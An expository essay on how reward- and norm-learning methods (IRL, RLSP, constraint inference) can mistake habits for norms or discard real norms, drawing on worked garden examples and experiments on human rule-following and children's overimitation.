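Another option is to make tapping reduce task reward. Suppose the owner moves the post so that tapping it lowers the reward for the walk by one unit, and the share of people who tap falls from 95% to 5%. A learner that knows about this reduction and sees equal numbers of old and new recordings now gives tapping a weight of 0.5, so the agent would no longer make a detour that loses more than half a unit. If 87% of people still tapped after the move, the weight would stay at 2.9, and the learner would have been right about how much task reward people would give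 up to tap.

Accounting for the extra effort of touching the post corrects the size of the weight but doesn't show whether a habit or a norm produces it, since both can respond to effort in the same way. Moving the post might also make people stop and think, which could weaken a habit regardless of the effort. The owner has to suspect that the post influences walkers before moving it. Walkers may also touch the hedge, look up at the window and wipe their feet twice, and each would need its own test.

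## When do learners discard real norms?

A learner can also make the opposite mistake and discard a norm that people really hold. This is easy to miss because a robot without the norm may still match everything in the recordings. The mistake matters only when breaking the norm would help the robot complete a new errand.

### Norms that nobody had a reason to break

People who never have a reason to cross a lawn don't reveal whether they would cross it if they had one. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) encountered this limit in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, with a method that needs no recordings. A robot looks at a room where a person, Alice, has been living. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle of the floor, Alice has probably been walking round it, so she probably cares about it.

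The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), assumes that Alice is soft-optimal and that the robot knows how the room works. Someone also has to list the features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases. For any weights θ on those features, RLSP adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state, s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past ending in s₀ | θ)

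It looks for weights that make this probability high, with a preference for small weights, and adds them to the reward that someone has specified for the robot's own job:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_specified

λ sets how much weight the task gets. Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five kinds of small grid world where the specified reward usually left out something that mattered.

| Test | What the robot saw | What it did |
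|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | An unbroken vase near Alice's route | Went round the vase |
| Toy train | A moving train that breaks if stepped on | Avoided the train, without caring where on the track it was |
| Apples | Two apples in a basket, more on the trees and no specified job | Harvested apples |
| Batteries | A running train and one battery left out of two | Put the battery in the train, even when its job was only to reach a door |
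| Distant vase | An unbroken vase far from Alice's route but on the robot's | Broke the vase |

Two simpler methods, one that penalises any change to the room and one that penalises any loss of options, avoided breaking the distant vase. But neither harvested apples, and neither kept the train running when the specified reward did not include doing so.

Fresh snow on a lawn illustrates why RLSP missed the distant vase. Suppose someone walks from the gate to the door and leaves the snow unmarked. At a temperature of 1, the probability of this is 88% if the walker holds a norm worth 4 against crossing the lawn and 12% if not, so the unmarked snow multiplies the odds of the norm by about 7. Now suppose the walker was going somewhere else, and crossing the lawn would have lowered their reward by 6. They would almost certainly have kept off the lawn even without the norm, so a hundred such walks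 multiply the odds by only 1.3. More recordings therefore help little unless some of them show people who had a reason to break the norm.

RLSP also gave carpets a small positive value, because most routes to Alice's door crossed them. The robot no longer made this error or broke the vase when it treated every starting point for Alice as equally likely. In some of the pasts it then considered, she would have walked through the distant vase, so finding the vase intact counted as evidence that she avoided vases. But this evidence comes from journeys that Alice may never have made. If the distant object had been a pile of leaves that she would happily have walked through, the same reasoning would have protected the leaves.

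The robot must also assume how long Alice has been in the room. If it overestimates this, it still tends to learn correctly what to avoid, because the vase seems to have survived for longer. But it may miss things she wants done, since someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps would seem not to care much about apples.

Methods that look for strict constraints have a similar limit. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, generate alternatives that do the task more efficiently than each demonstration and treat them as unsafe, since the demonstrator would otherwise have chosen one. If no better route crosses a flower bed, the method has no such evidence that the bed is off limits. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* uses a similar idea. In four simulated mazes, the learned and true forbidden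 regions shared an average of 71% of their combined area. A competing method reached 43%, even though it also had recordings that could include violations.

Scheutz and Little avoid losing untested prohibitions by forbidding every action that nobody has demonstrated. They recorded 1,000 trips to the shopping baskets in a simulated supermarket, and their learner found a single "obligatory" action in each of 278 of the 349 positions it had to learn about. Most of these actions were presumably just the quickest way to the baskets. If the agent reaches a position that nobody visited in the recordings, it has no permitted action.

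### Errors in the supplied task reward

Subtraction can also remove part of a norm if the supplied task reward is wrong. Suppose this reward is r_task + e, where e is the error. The total reward behind the behaviour is still r_task + r_norm, so subtraction leaves

(r_task + r_norm) − (r_task + e) = r_norm − e

On the old errand, the learner adds the supplied reward back and the error cancels, so the robot behaves as people do. On a new errand with a correct reward r′_task, the error remains, and the robot optimizes r′_task + r_norm − e.

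The table shows what happens in the garden if the observer misjudges the value of crossing the lawn. The temperature is 1 and the norm is worth 4. In the last column, the next errand has the same true values, and somebody has now measured them correctly.

| Supplied value of crossing | Error | Norm inferred | Robot takes the path, old errand | Robot takes the path, next errand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
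| 7 | −3 | 1 | 88% | 27% |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 88% | 88% |
| 13 | +3 | 7 | 88% | 99% |

If the observer values crossing at 6, the norm vanishes altogether.

More recordings of this errand won't reveal the error, because every row already fits them. Other errands help if the observer makes different errors on them. Someone who undervalues one short cut by 3 and values another correctly will infer norms worth 1 and 4, and the mismatch shows that something is wrong. If they undervalue every short cut by 3, they will infer a norm worth 1 each time and see no mismatch. This does no harm as long as the same person writes the next task reward, because the new error cancels the old one. Once somebody corrects the task reward, the errors no longer cancel and the robot starts crossing lawns.

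A learner can discard a real norm by mistaking it for part of the task. Glazer and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying the exact task reward. Jang and colleagues' rule doesn't need a supplied reward, but a learner using it can still make this mistake.

The supplied reward may also leave out the goal, as it did in two robot tasks with camera images described in *Residual Reward Models*. Agents trained on the supplied reward alone almost never succeeded, but agents that also had the learned residual solved both tasks because the residual provided the missing goal. The residual is useful for completing the original task, but an observer who mistook it for a norm would carry the old goal into the next task.

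Demonstrators can be wrong about the task too. If people in the garden think the short cut gains 5 when it actually gains 2, only 27% will take the path. An observer who knows the true gain will then infer that the norm is worth 1 instead of 4. Villin and colleagues prove that when experts act on a slightly wrong reward, the learned reward transfers about as well as the experts' own behaviour. More demonstrations therefore bring the learner closer to what the experts did, including their mistake.

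### Penalties of the wrong size

A perfect demonstrator's behaviour gives only a lower bound on a norm's strength, so a learner can mistake an absolute ban for a small penalty. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* points out that a penalty's effect depends on the task reward, whereas a ban holds whatever the reward. An agent that has learned the penalty will break the ban once a task offers enough reward. Varying the tasks, as in repeated inverse reinforcement learning, would fix this.

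*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of failure in a driving simulator. Cars trained by IRL usually avoided crashing, which would also have reduced their task reward, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the task. Violations became much more frequent when the researchers combined the learned penalty with a new task reward, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. In separate grid tests, even a learner that knew the true task rewards and inferred only the shared penalty broke the constraints.

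Some norms can't be expressed as a fixed penalty. Suppose neighbours agree to cross the lawn on at most three errands in ten, so that the grass can recover. People who want to save time will cross on exactly 30% of errands, whether the reward for crossing is 2 or 5. An agent that maximises reward will always cross if the penalty is smaller than that reward, and never cross if it is larger. It can cross 30% of the time only if the two are equal, so the penalty would have to be both 2 and 5. Lindner and colleagues prove that, in general, a shared penalty may not exist even when the observer knows every task reward, so more data can't help a learner that can represent only penalties.

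Their own method instead allows only behaviour whose average features, such as time spent on the grass, match some mixture of what the demonstrators did. It never permits a violation if all the demonstrators were safe and the learner knows these averages exactly. But it needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well, and with too few the learner sometimes stopped before the junction and stayed there.

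### Norms that depend on the past

A reward on the current state can't represent a duty such as returning a borrowed ladder unless the state records the loan.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested IRL on a duty of this kind. A simulated robot should care for a patient from the moment the patient consents until the patient withdraws consent. Each signal lasts only one step, so the robot has to remember the last one. They gave a standard IRL algorithm 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each and repeated the experiment 500 times. In every trial, on 30–70% of steps, the resulting robot either gave care without consent or withheld care that the patient wanted.

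This is weaker evidence about memory than it seems, because the state also recorded whether the robot had given care on the previous step. A robot that obeys each signal and otherwise repeats its last action would follow the norm, although a single mistake would continue until the next signal. The algorithm couldn't learn this rule because it assigned rewards only to states. The signals arrive at random and the robot's action affects only whether the next state includes care, so whichever action is better in one state is better in all of them. The robot therefore always gives care or never does, which is wrong about half the time. The algorithm could have learned the right rule if the reward had also depended on the action.

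*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) gives a smaller, more convincing example. An agent moves between three states, and in the middle one the right action depends on which of the other two it has just left. Nothing in the middle state shows which one that was. Any policy based only on the current state is therefore wrong half the time, so no reward for individual steps can make an agent follow the norms.

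Whether a norm applies can also depend on things the learner can see. Recording all of these in the state makes the number of states grow quickly, since five guests who each may or may not want a drink already give 32 combinations. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues instead learn one reward for each norm and a separate function for when each applies. They simulated a supply car that should meet a marathon runner when the runner stops to rest and otherwise keep out of the way. With five possible stops and 500 demonstrations, their method learned both norms fairly well. Ordinary Bayesian IRL, which put everything in the state, helped the runner less often and never learned to tell the two situations apart. It did better with 500 demonstrations than with 100, so more data makes up some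 of the difference.

### Would explicit rules keep more norms?

Kasenberg and colleagues propose *norm inference*, which looks for rules instead of rewards. They write the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "at the next step" and "until". The consent norm then becomes a single formula. Their algorithm searches for short formulas that the demonstrators break much less than a random agent would. It measures a violation by the smallest number of time steps that must be deleted to make the rest of the record comply, and later steps count for less.

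This handles memory, but it doesn't separate norms from habits. In the garden, a random walker would break "always keep off the grass" half the time and people break it 12% of the time, a gap of 38 percentage points. A random walker would also break "always tap the gatepost" half the time, but people break it 5% of the time. That gap is 45 points, so the habit looks like the better norm.

Kasenberg and colleagues didn't run norm inference on the consent task, because finding such a complex formula would take a long time. They tested it on small grids where the demonstrators pursued random rewards and followed no norms. In many of the 50 trials, following the inferred rules earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrators got. Later work, such as *ILCL* (2025), also infers temporal-logic constraints.

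Scheutz and Little argue for explicit rules partly because their supermarket test of IRL recovered the task but not the norms. They trained the demonstrator with a reward of 1,000 for reaching the baskets, a penalty of 1 per step and a penalty of 50 for each norm violation. After about 50 hours, IRL had recovered something like the basket reward and the step penalty, but nothing useful about the norms. However, the state contained only the agent's position, so a reward based on it couldn't represent a norm such as keeping a distance from other shoppers.

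Their own agent, which could choose only among demonstrated actions, reached the baskets almost every time from the start of training. An unrestricted agent needed about 1,500 attempts to do well. Much of the restricted agent's advantage comes from copying, since in most positions it had only one action available.

A second algorithm compares recordings of shoppers with different shopping lists and records what changes between places they all visit. From two recordings, it inferred that shoppers must take a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. These steps include both a norm, paying, and the task itself, filling the basket. The algorithm would also miss most prohibitions, because a shopper who never bumps into anyone produces no change for it to detect.

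An ordinary reward can represent the consent norm if the state includes the patient's last signal, so the usual reply to the argument for explicit rules is that designers can add memory to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that designers can't know what to add unless they already know the norm. Storing the whole history doesn't work either, because the agent would never be in the same state twice and so couldn't generalise. The remaining option is to learn what to remember, and they point out that norm inference does this.

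This last answer makes the choice between rewards and rules less important, since a reward learner could also learn what to remember. Scheutz and Little themselves suggest reward machines, which track what has happened so far and can change the reward accordingly. To keep the norm, the learner has to consider the right kind of memory, and more recordings won't help if it doesn't.

### Violations, exceptions and disagreement

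A learner that expects perfect compliance can discard a real norm because of rare violations. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known reward and repeatedly add the strict constraint that best explains the demonstrations, so their method cannot infer a ban that was broken even once in the demonstrations. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, likewise treat everything in the demonstrations as allowed. Collecting more demonstrations makes the problem worse because people have more chances to break the norm.

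*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) avoids this by assuming that people break norms at some low rate. Suppose people who hold the norm about the grass break it 5% of the time, while people without it cross 88% of the time. Each crossing divides the odds of the norm by about 18, and each walk round multiplies them by about 8. Two walks round outweigh one crossing, so further recordings strengthen the evidence for the norm.

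Exceptions are harder to handle because they are part of the norm. Suppose that keeping off the grass is worth 6, but everyone agrees that people may cross in an emergency, which happens on one walk in ten. If 98% of people take the path on ordinary walks and nobody does in emergencies, 88% take it overall. A learner that can't see which walks were emergencies will then infer a norm worth only 4. A robot that maximises reward using this estimate will cross when an ordinary short cut gains 5, although most people would go round. It will also keep to the path in an emergency on the original errand, when everyone would cross.

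Glazier and colleagues mention exceptional circumstances as a reason to learn soft penalties instead of strict bans. A soft penalty lets an agent break a norm when it has enough to gain, but it can't represent a rule about which reasons count. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that rigid interpretations of a norm often miss its purpose, and that a learner may need to make that purpose explicit. Recording the reason for each walk could correct the estimate of 4, which more recordings alone wouldn't do.

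Disagreement among demonstrators has a similar effect. Pooling the regular walkers with visitors who didn't know to keep off the grass lowered the estimated strength of the norm from 4 to 2. A robot with the pooled norm will cross the grass whenever the short cut gains 3, although most of the regular walkers would go round. More recordings make the wrong estimate more precise but don't correct it, unless they also show who is walking.

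### Learners that prefer small rewards

Most learners also penalise large weights, to avoid overfitting to a few recordings. RLSP does this with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, which is equivalent to penalising the square of each weight. The penalty shrinks the weights of real norms, but more data does correct this. In the garden, with a prior standard deviation of 1, a norm worth 4 is estimated at about 2.5 after ten walks, 3.7 after a hundred and 4.0 after a thousand.

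A penalty proportional to the weight, which learners use to get sparse rewards, can remove a weak norm completely. A norm with a weight of 0.5 raises the share of people who take the path only from 12% to 18%. If the learner subtracts 10 from the log-likelihood for each unit of weight, it infers no norm from a hundred walks. From a thousand walks, it infers a norm with a weight of about 0.4.

*Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead penalises the distance between each task's weights and the average over all tasks. This helps when tasks are similar, but it can weaken a norm that applies to only one of them. Suppose a learner sees demonstrations of parking and of five tasks where nobody could box in a neighbour. It may give courtesy no weight in those five, and the average will then pull down the weight of courtesy in parking.

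In all these cases, more data helps only if it increases the weight of the fit relative to the penalty. Some algorithms average the fit over the recordings instead of adding it up, and leave the penalty unchanged. Such an algorithm could infer a norm worth 2.5 from ten recorded walks and still infer 2.5 from a million.

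## What do experiments on people show about following and copying norms?

Most of the demonstrators so far have been simulated or invented, but experiments with real people have studied both how people follow norms and how they copy them. Economists pay people for a task and then ask them to follow a rule that costs them money, which shows how much of the task reward they will give up. Psychologists demonstrate a task that includes a needless step and see whether the learner copies it.

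### How much is a pointless rule worth?

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) ran experiments with 14,034 people, nearly all of them online. In the main task, participants move a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then over a finishing line. They start with a dollar and lose five cents a second, and the light turns green after 12 seconds. They read that going as fast as possible earns the most, but also that the rule is to wait for green. People who wait usually end up with about $0.35, compared with about $0.85 for people who don't. Participants act alone and anonymously, nobody punishes them, and breaking the rule hurts no one.

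Money is the known task reward here, and participants earned 50 cents more by breaking the rule. Even so, 70% waited. When participants first had to answer questions about what each choice would pay, 58% waited. The questions may have cleared up misunderstandings, or they may have made people think about a choice they would otherwise have made by default. Either way, 58% is probably the better estimate of how many people prefer to follow the rule.

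The everyday habit of stopping at red lights explains little of the result, because most people followed the rule even without a traffic light. When Gächter and colleagues replaced the light with a grey waiting area and a cross that disappeared, 60% still waited. *The resilience of rule compliance in a polarized society* (Suri, Gächter and colleagues, 2026) used vanishing coins and a minus sign that turned into a plus, and 57.8% followed the rule.

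As in the garden, most people act against the task reward. In the soft-optimal model, the rule must be worth more than 50 cents, but how much more can't be estimated from a single price. A further experiment with about 2,000 people changed the price. For some participants, breaking the rule also cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross.

| Version of the task | Expected cost of waiting | Share who waited |
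|---|---|---|
| Original | $0.50 | 55% |
| Breaking the rule cancels the donation | $0.50 | 61% |
| The same, with a 10% chance that rule-breakers lose all their earnings | $0.42 | 62% |
| The same, with a 90% chance | −$0.27 | 78% |

The soft-optimal model fits the second and last rows if the temperature is about 97 cents and waiting is worth about 95 cents when the donation is at stake. At the same temperature, the first row implies that following the rule is worth 68 cents on its own. The model then predicts 63% for the third row, close to the 62% observed, although this is an easy test because a 10% risk hardly changes the price. These are rough calculations from the published averages, and they assume that a penalty changes only the price, when people may also see it as a sign that somebody takes the rule seriously.

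Much of the noise implied by the temperature of 97 cents is probably lasting differences between people. With only 50 cents at stake, a temperature that high would mean that each person chose almost at random, but Gächter and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did a similar task twice, a month apart, and each person's tendency to follow the rule was stable. Few individuals may therefore value the rule at close to 68 cents.

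### Where does the value of the rule come from?

In their CRISP framework, Gächter and colleagues attribute conformity (C) to four causes: respect for rules (R), incentives (I), social expectations (S) and social preferences (P), meaning concern for other people's welfare. In the donation experiment, adding social preferences raised conformity by 7 percentage points, and strengthening incentives by replacing the weak punishment with the strong one raised it by another 16.

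To measure social expectations, researchers asked 317 people whether they would wait in each of five situations, one of which would determine their pay. For half of these people, the situations differed in how many others disapproved of breaking the rule. For the other half, the situations differed in how many others followed it. Beliefs about others' disapproval and compliance are close to what Bicchieri calls normative and empirical expectations, respectively.

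| Response | When others' disapproval varied | When others' compliance varied |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in every situation | 19% | 20% |
| Never waits | 29% | 34% |
| Waits once enough others disapprove or comply | 30% | 31% |
| No consistent pattern | 22% | 15% |

A recording of someone waiting doesn't show whether they would wait in every situation or only when enough others do. In another experiment, participants did the task with replays of up to six earlier participants on screen. With no replays, 77% waited, compared with 55% when all six people on screen broke the rule. Seeing others follow the rule made no significant difference. A norm estimated from people acting alone would overstate how often people surrounded by rule-breakers follow the rule.

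In two pooled experiments, about 23% of people waited regardless of what others did or thought. Gächter and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on respect for rules, which they define as any rule-following that doesn't depend on the other three causes. Respect for rules is therefore also a residual, and could include a habit of doing as one is told or a wish to please the experimenter. Gächter and colleagues respond to the second possibility by arguing that a rule is by nature a demand for certain behaviour, so the effect of that demand is what they set out to study.

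Suri and colleagues tested whether compliance with a rule depends on who set it. They varied the rule-setter in a study of 8,340 Americans recruited before and after the 2024 presidential election. Compliance was 57.8% when the experimenter had set the rule, 52.6% when a supporter of the participant's own party had, and 52.3% when a supporter of the opposing party had. The experimenter's authority may account for a few percentage points, but most of the compliance remained without it. How close people felt to the rule-setter mattered somewhat more than party. Of those who felt close, 55.7% complied, compared with 50.3% of those who felt distant.

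These results also support the earlier data, from 2014 to 2018, which a 2021 rerun had failed to reproduce. The supplement to *Why people follow rules* reports that the rerun found only 25% compliance. The rerun was probably faulty, because 60% of its participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40% said they had done a similar task before. Suri and colleagues used a different recruitment platform and got nearly the original figure.

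### Measuring the norm separately

A second measurement can help to separate a norm from a habit if only the norm affects it. Krupka and Weber devised one in 2013 and used it to estimate how much weight people give to norms as well as to money. Gächter and colleagues used their method, in which spectators rate each action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenter then pairs the spectators at random and rewards both if their ratings of a randomly chosen action match. Gächter and colleagues paid both spectators $2 for a match. Spectators therefore do best to give the rating they expect from others, which is usually the shared view.

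In the garden, let N be the gap between the ratings for taking the path and crossing the lawn, and let w be what each point of that gap is worth to a walker. With c for the cost of the detour and h for habit, the model becomes

log(share taking the path / share crossing) = h + (wN − c)/τ

As before, changing c alone can't separate the habit from the norm, but comparing gardens with different ratings can. Suppose the temperature is 1 and c is 2 in both of two gardens. In the first, the ratings differ by 3 points and 88% of people take the path. In the second, they differ by 1 point and 50% do. The only solution is w = 1 and h = 1, so in the first garden the norm is worth 3 and habit is worth 1. If habit were ignored, the norm would seem to be worth 4.

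If spectators rate tapping the gatepost and not tapping it as equally appropriate, N is zero, and the tap is not a social norm, whatever the value of w and however often people do it.

The calculation assumes that the habit is equally strong in both gardens and that every point on the scale is worth the same. It needs data on behaviour as well as ratings, because people don't always do what they consider appropriate. In the traffic-light task, 90% of spectators rated breaking the rule as inappropriate, but 42% of the participants who had answered the questions about pay broke it.

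Asking people what *most people* think, rather than what they themselves think, can detect a norm that they privately dislike, such as veiling in Bicchieri's example. But it would miss a moral rule that one person holds and their neighbours don't share.

### What children copy and chimpanzees leave out

Learners see a behaviour without being told which parts matter. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) studied this problem using a box that contained a reward. A demonstrator removed a bolt from the top and pushed a stick into the hole beneath, where it hit a barrier. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out the reward. Only the steps at the front were necessary. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was clear, so observers could see the barrier.

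Twelve young chimpanzees and sixteen children aged 3 and 4 took part. Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box made a median of 59% of their stick insertions into the useless top hole, but only 6% when they had the clear box. Those that began with the clear box hardly ever used the top hole, and mostly continued to ignore it when they got the opaque box. The children made 71–80% of their insertions into the top hole whichever box they had.

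In a pilot study, some children told the experimenter they thought copying was the game, which may have been why they copied. In the main experiment, the experimenter therefore told the children to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room, while a hidden camera recorded them. The children still copied the needless steps, and typically put the bolt and door back before calling the experimenter in.

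In the garden example, a learner that behaved like the chimpanzees would skip the gatepost habit, but it would also cross the lawn, because keeping to the path isn't needed to reach the door either. A learner that behaved like the children would keep both the habit and the norm of staying on the path.

### Mistake, friendliness or norm?

Psychologists call the copying of needless steps *overimitation*, and they have three main explanations for it. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) proposed the causal explanation, that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as necessary for the result. They trained children to spot needless steps, such as stroking a plastic jar with a feather before taking out a toy, and then told them to leave such steps out. The children still copied needless steps on new objects. The affiliative explanation is that children know the step is useless but copy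 it to please or resemble the demonstrator. The normative explanation is that they see the step as part of doing the activity properly, just as not carrying the ball into the goal is part of playing football properly.

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, point out that copying alone can't decide between these three explanations, because all of them predict it. Children's expectations of others are more informative. A child who was only mistaken about the mechanism has no reason to object once someone gets the result without the extra step, and one who wants to be like the demonstrator has no obvious reason to demand the same of anyone else. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) explain in a later review that, on the normative view, the learner assumes that everyone ought to follow the norm and that leaving the step out is a mistake.

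Kenward (2012) found that children criticised someone who left out a needless step. Keupp and colleagues then varied how the demonstrator presented the activity to 95 children aged 3 and 5. In one game, the demonstrator turned a clock hand on a separate box and then released a marble that rang a bell. Turning the clock hand did nothing. Some children heard the demonstrator call this "ringing the bells". Others first saw how to ring the bell, then heard the demonstrator call the whole sequence "daxing", a made-up word. A puppet later played the game twice, once with the needless step and once without.

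The children copied the step about equally often in both groups. When the puppet left it out, they protested in 29% of trials, and about half of the children protested at least once. They hardly ever protested when the puppet included it. They protested more often after "daxing" than after "ringing the bells", even counting only protests made after the bell had rung. The demonstration therefore changed what children thought others should do, but the difference wasn't noticeable in how often they copied the step themselves.

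This is good evidence that some overimitation is normative, but most omissions drew no protest. Keupp and colleagues suggest that children who copied without protesting may have seen the step as the demonstrator's mannerism, worth imitating but not binding on others. They also suggest that children may show "promiscuous normativity", a readiness to see norms where there are none. The experimenters had invented the needless steps, so the children who protested were enforcing a norm that hadn't existed before the experiment.

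Causal confusion explains several other findings less well. Speidel (2020) found that overimitation increased between the ages of two and a half and five, whereas a mistake about how things work should fade as children learn more. Speidel also found that children copied needless steps from a video even after they had seen and used the efficient method. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* reports that children who copied a needless action later rated it as sillier than children who had left it out.

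There is also evidence that children copy to fit in. In an experiment described in *The influence of peers on the tendency of 3- and 4-year-old children*, children who had been using an efficient method began adding needless steps after seeing several other children do so, then dropped them when they could do the task in private. This looks more like conforming in public than following a rule they had accepted.

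But motives like these may affect copying only when children stop to think. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021), five-year-olds saw one adult tear up another's picture and a third adult comfort the victim. They then copied needless steps as much from the adult who had torn the picture as from the one who had helped. After the other adult showed them the efficient method, copying fell in both groups. Only the children who had learned the needless steps from the helpful adult still used them more than children who had seen no demonstration. Schleihauf and Hoehl conclude that children often copy first without much thought, and weigh their social motives once they know there is a choice.

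No single explanation covers all of this. That matters for a machine that learns from people, because some of its demonstrators' behaviour may have started as overimitation. For example, walkers may tap the gatepost because they once saw someone else do it.

### Adults and other cultures

Adults overimitate too. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put a transparent puzzle box among the games for visitors at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor opened it with needless steps while a real visitor was nearby, then moved on. None of the participants knew they were in an experiment. Of the 100 people who saw this and got the box open, 84 copied at least some of the needless steps. Only 18 of 121 people who hadn't seen it did anything similar. Adults copied as much as children.

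The zoo visitors seem unlikely to have copied to please anyone, since nobody had asked them to copy and the stranger they copied had walked away. Some may have assumed that the extra steps had a purpose they couldn't see. Trying the steps took only a few seconds, so the result, like the taps on the gatepost, doesn't show what people would give up to copy them.

Researchers have found overimitation in several cultures, but not at the same age or rate everywhere. Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, tested 208 children in a French city and in rural Serbia. The task was to lift a small bucket out of a jar with a pipe cleaner bent into a hook. Some children saw an adult circle the jar with a piece of string first, and about a third of them copied that step, boys more often than girls. Frick and colleagues also cite a study in which children without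 formal schooling began to overimitate only at seven.

The tools may help explain the low rate in this task. In most puzzle-box experiments, the demonstrator uses the same stick for the useful and the useless steps. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* suggests that when a tool does something useful in one step, its other uses look relevant too. If so, some overimitation comes from the design of the box and is weak evidence about norms.

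### The cues that a recording leaves out

Children often copy intentional actions but not mistakes or failed attempts (Over, 2013). In an experiment cited by Horner and Whiten, three-year-olds left out a needless action when the demonstrator followed it with "Oops". Marsh (2019) found that children copied needless actions less when the experimenter turned away than when she watched them or left the room, perhaps because turning away suggests a loss of interest. They copied more when the box used in the experiment was new to them.

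Children also use other cues to judge that an action is a convention. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025) reviews experiments in which children copied more faithfully after hearing normative language, or after seeing two people do the same thing in parallel. The paper's own experiment with 101 children found no further effect when two people operated the same box together. According to Butler (2015), simply seeing a knowledgeable person use an object in one way can lead children to protest when others use it differently. Schleihauf and Hoehl add that the action itself can provide cues, such as repetition or a sequence that leaves everything as it was.

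A bare record of states and actions keeps only some of these cues.

| Cue | What it suggests | Is it in the record? |
|---|---|---|
| A name for the whole activity, or words such as "must" | Convention | No |
| "Oops" | Mistake | No |
| The demonstrator's gaze and attention | Whether the action is meant for the learner | No |
| Others protesting when someone leaves the step out | Norm | No |
| Several people doing the same thing in parallel | Convention | Only if it covers them together |
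| A visible mechanism | Whether the step is a means | Yes, if the learner knows the transitions |
| Repetition with no lasting effect | Ritual | Yes |

The last cue is unreliable on its own because it fits habits as well as rituals. Walkers tap the gatepost every day, though this has no effect, and a learner that relied only on this cue would mistake the habit for a convention. The record of someone waiting at the red light is also incomplete, because the rule was in the written instructions and not in the participants' behaviour.

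Protest is probably the most useful cue to add. The recordings already include the 12% of walkers who cross the lawn and the 5% who don't tap the post, but not anyone's reaction. Suppose that neighbours can see the gate, and that each breach of a real norm has a 29% chance of drawing an objection, the rate in the experiment with the puppet. If tapping were a norm, the chance of ten omissions all passing without an objection would be only about 3%. Since 5% of walkers don't tap, an observer would need to watch about 200 walks to see ten omissions.

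## How can an agent act when the separation stays uncertain?

A robot may have to cross the garden long before anyone has watched 200 walkers and noted who objects. It must then choose a route and decide whether to tap the gatepost, without knowing which of the two regularities is a norm.

### Which mistake costs more?

Keeping a pointless habit usually wastes a little effort, while dropping a norm can harm other people. Suppose crossing the lawn saves the robot 2 units of task reward. Let p be the probability that people avoid the lawn because of a norm, and H the harm that crossing does if they do. Going round costs 2 for certain and crossing costs pH on average, so going round is better when

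p > 2/H

The walkers would give up as much as 4 units to follow the norm of keeping off the grass. If crossing the grass also does 4 units of harm, the robot should go round when p is above 50%. But crossing may harm the owner more than that. If it does 20 units of harm, the threshold falls to 10%.

The threshold for the gatepost is lower still. If a tap takes 0.1 units of effort and leaving out a required tap does 4 units of harm, the robot should tap whenever the probability of a norm is above 2.5%. Suppose the probability starts at 50%, which is only an assumption, and neighbours object to 29% of breaches of a real norm, the rate in the puppet experiment. After ten omissions without an objection, the probability is 3.2%, so the robot should still tap. An eleventh would lower it to 2.3%, and the robot could stop.

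Tapping adds little delay only if the robot does it once in passing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate step can keep an agent at that step. If an errand takes 100 steps and earns a reward of 8, or 0.08 per step, a reward of 0.1 per tap is enough to keep the robot tapping. A designer who wants to keep the habit as a precaution should therefore tell the robot to tap once per visit instead of rewarding each tap.

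### Guarding against the worst case

Most IRL methods pick one of the rewards that fit the recordings, more or less arbitrarily, and act on it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping all of them. For each possible choice, the learner calculates the loss under each compatible reward, relative to the best choice under that reward. It then picks the choice whose largest loss is smallest.

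Suppose the two candidates for the lawn are no norm and a norm whose breach does 20 units of harm. Going round loses at most 2, if there is no norm. Crossing loses 18 if there is a norm (the harm minus the 2 saved), so the robot goes round. A robot that can choose at random does slightly better by this measure if it crosses on one errand in ten, because its average loss is then 1.8 under either candidate.

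This calculation doesn't use p, which helps when nobody can estimate it, but a far-fetched candidate then counts as much as a likely one. If no walker ever crosses, the recordings fit a penalty of any size, and the largest loss has no limit unless the learner caps the rewards. Likewise, if every walker taps the post, the recordings fit a reward of any size for tapping, so a robot guarding against the worst case might take a long detour to tap it in case tapping is worth 1,000.

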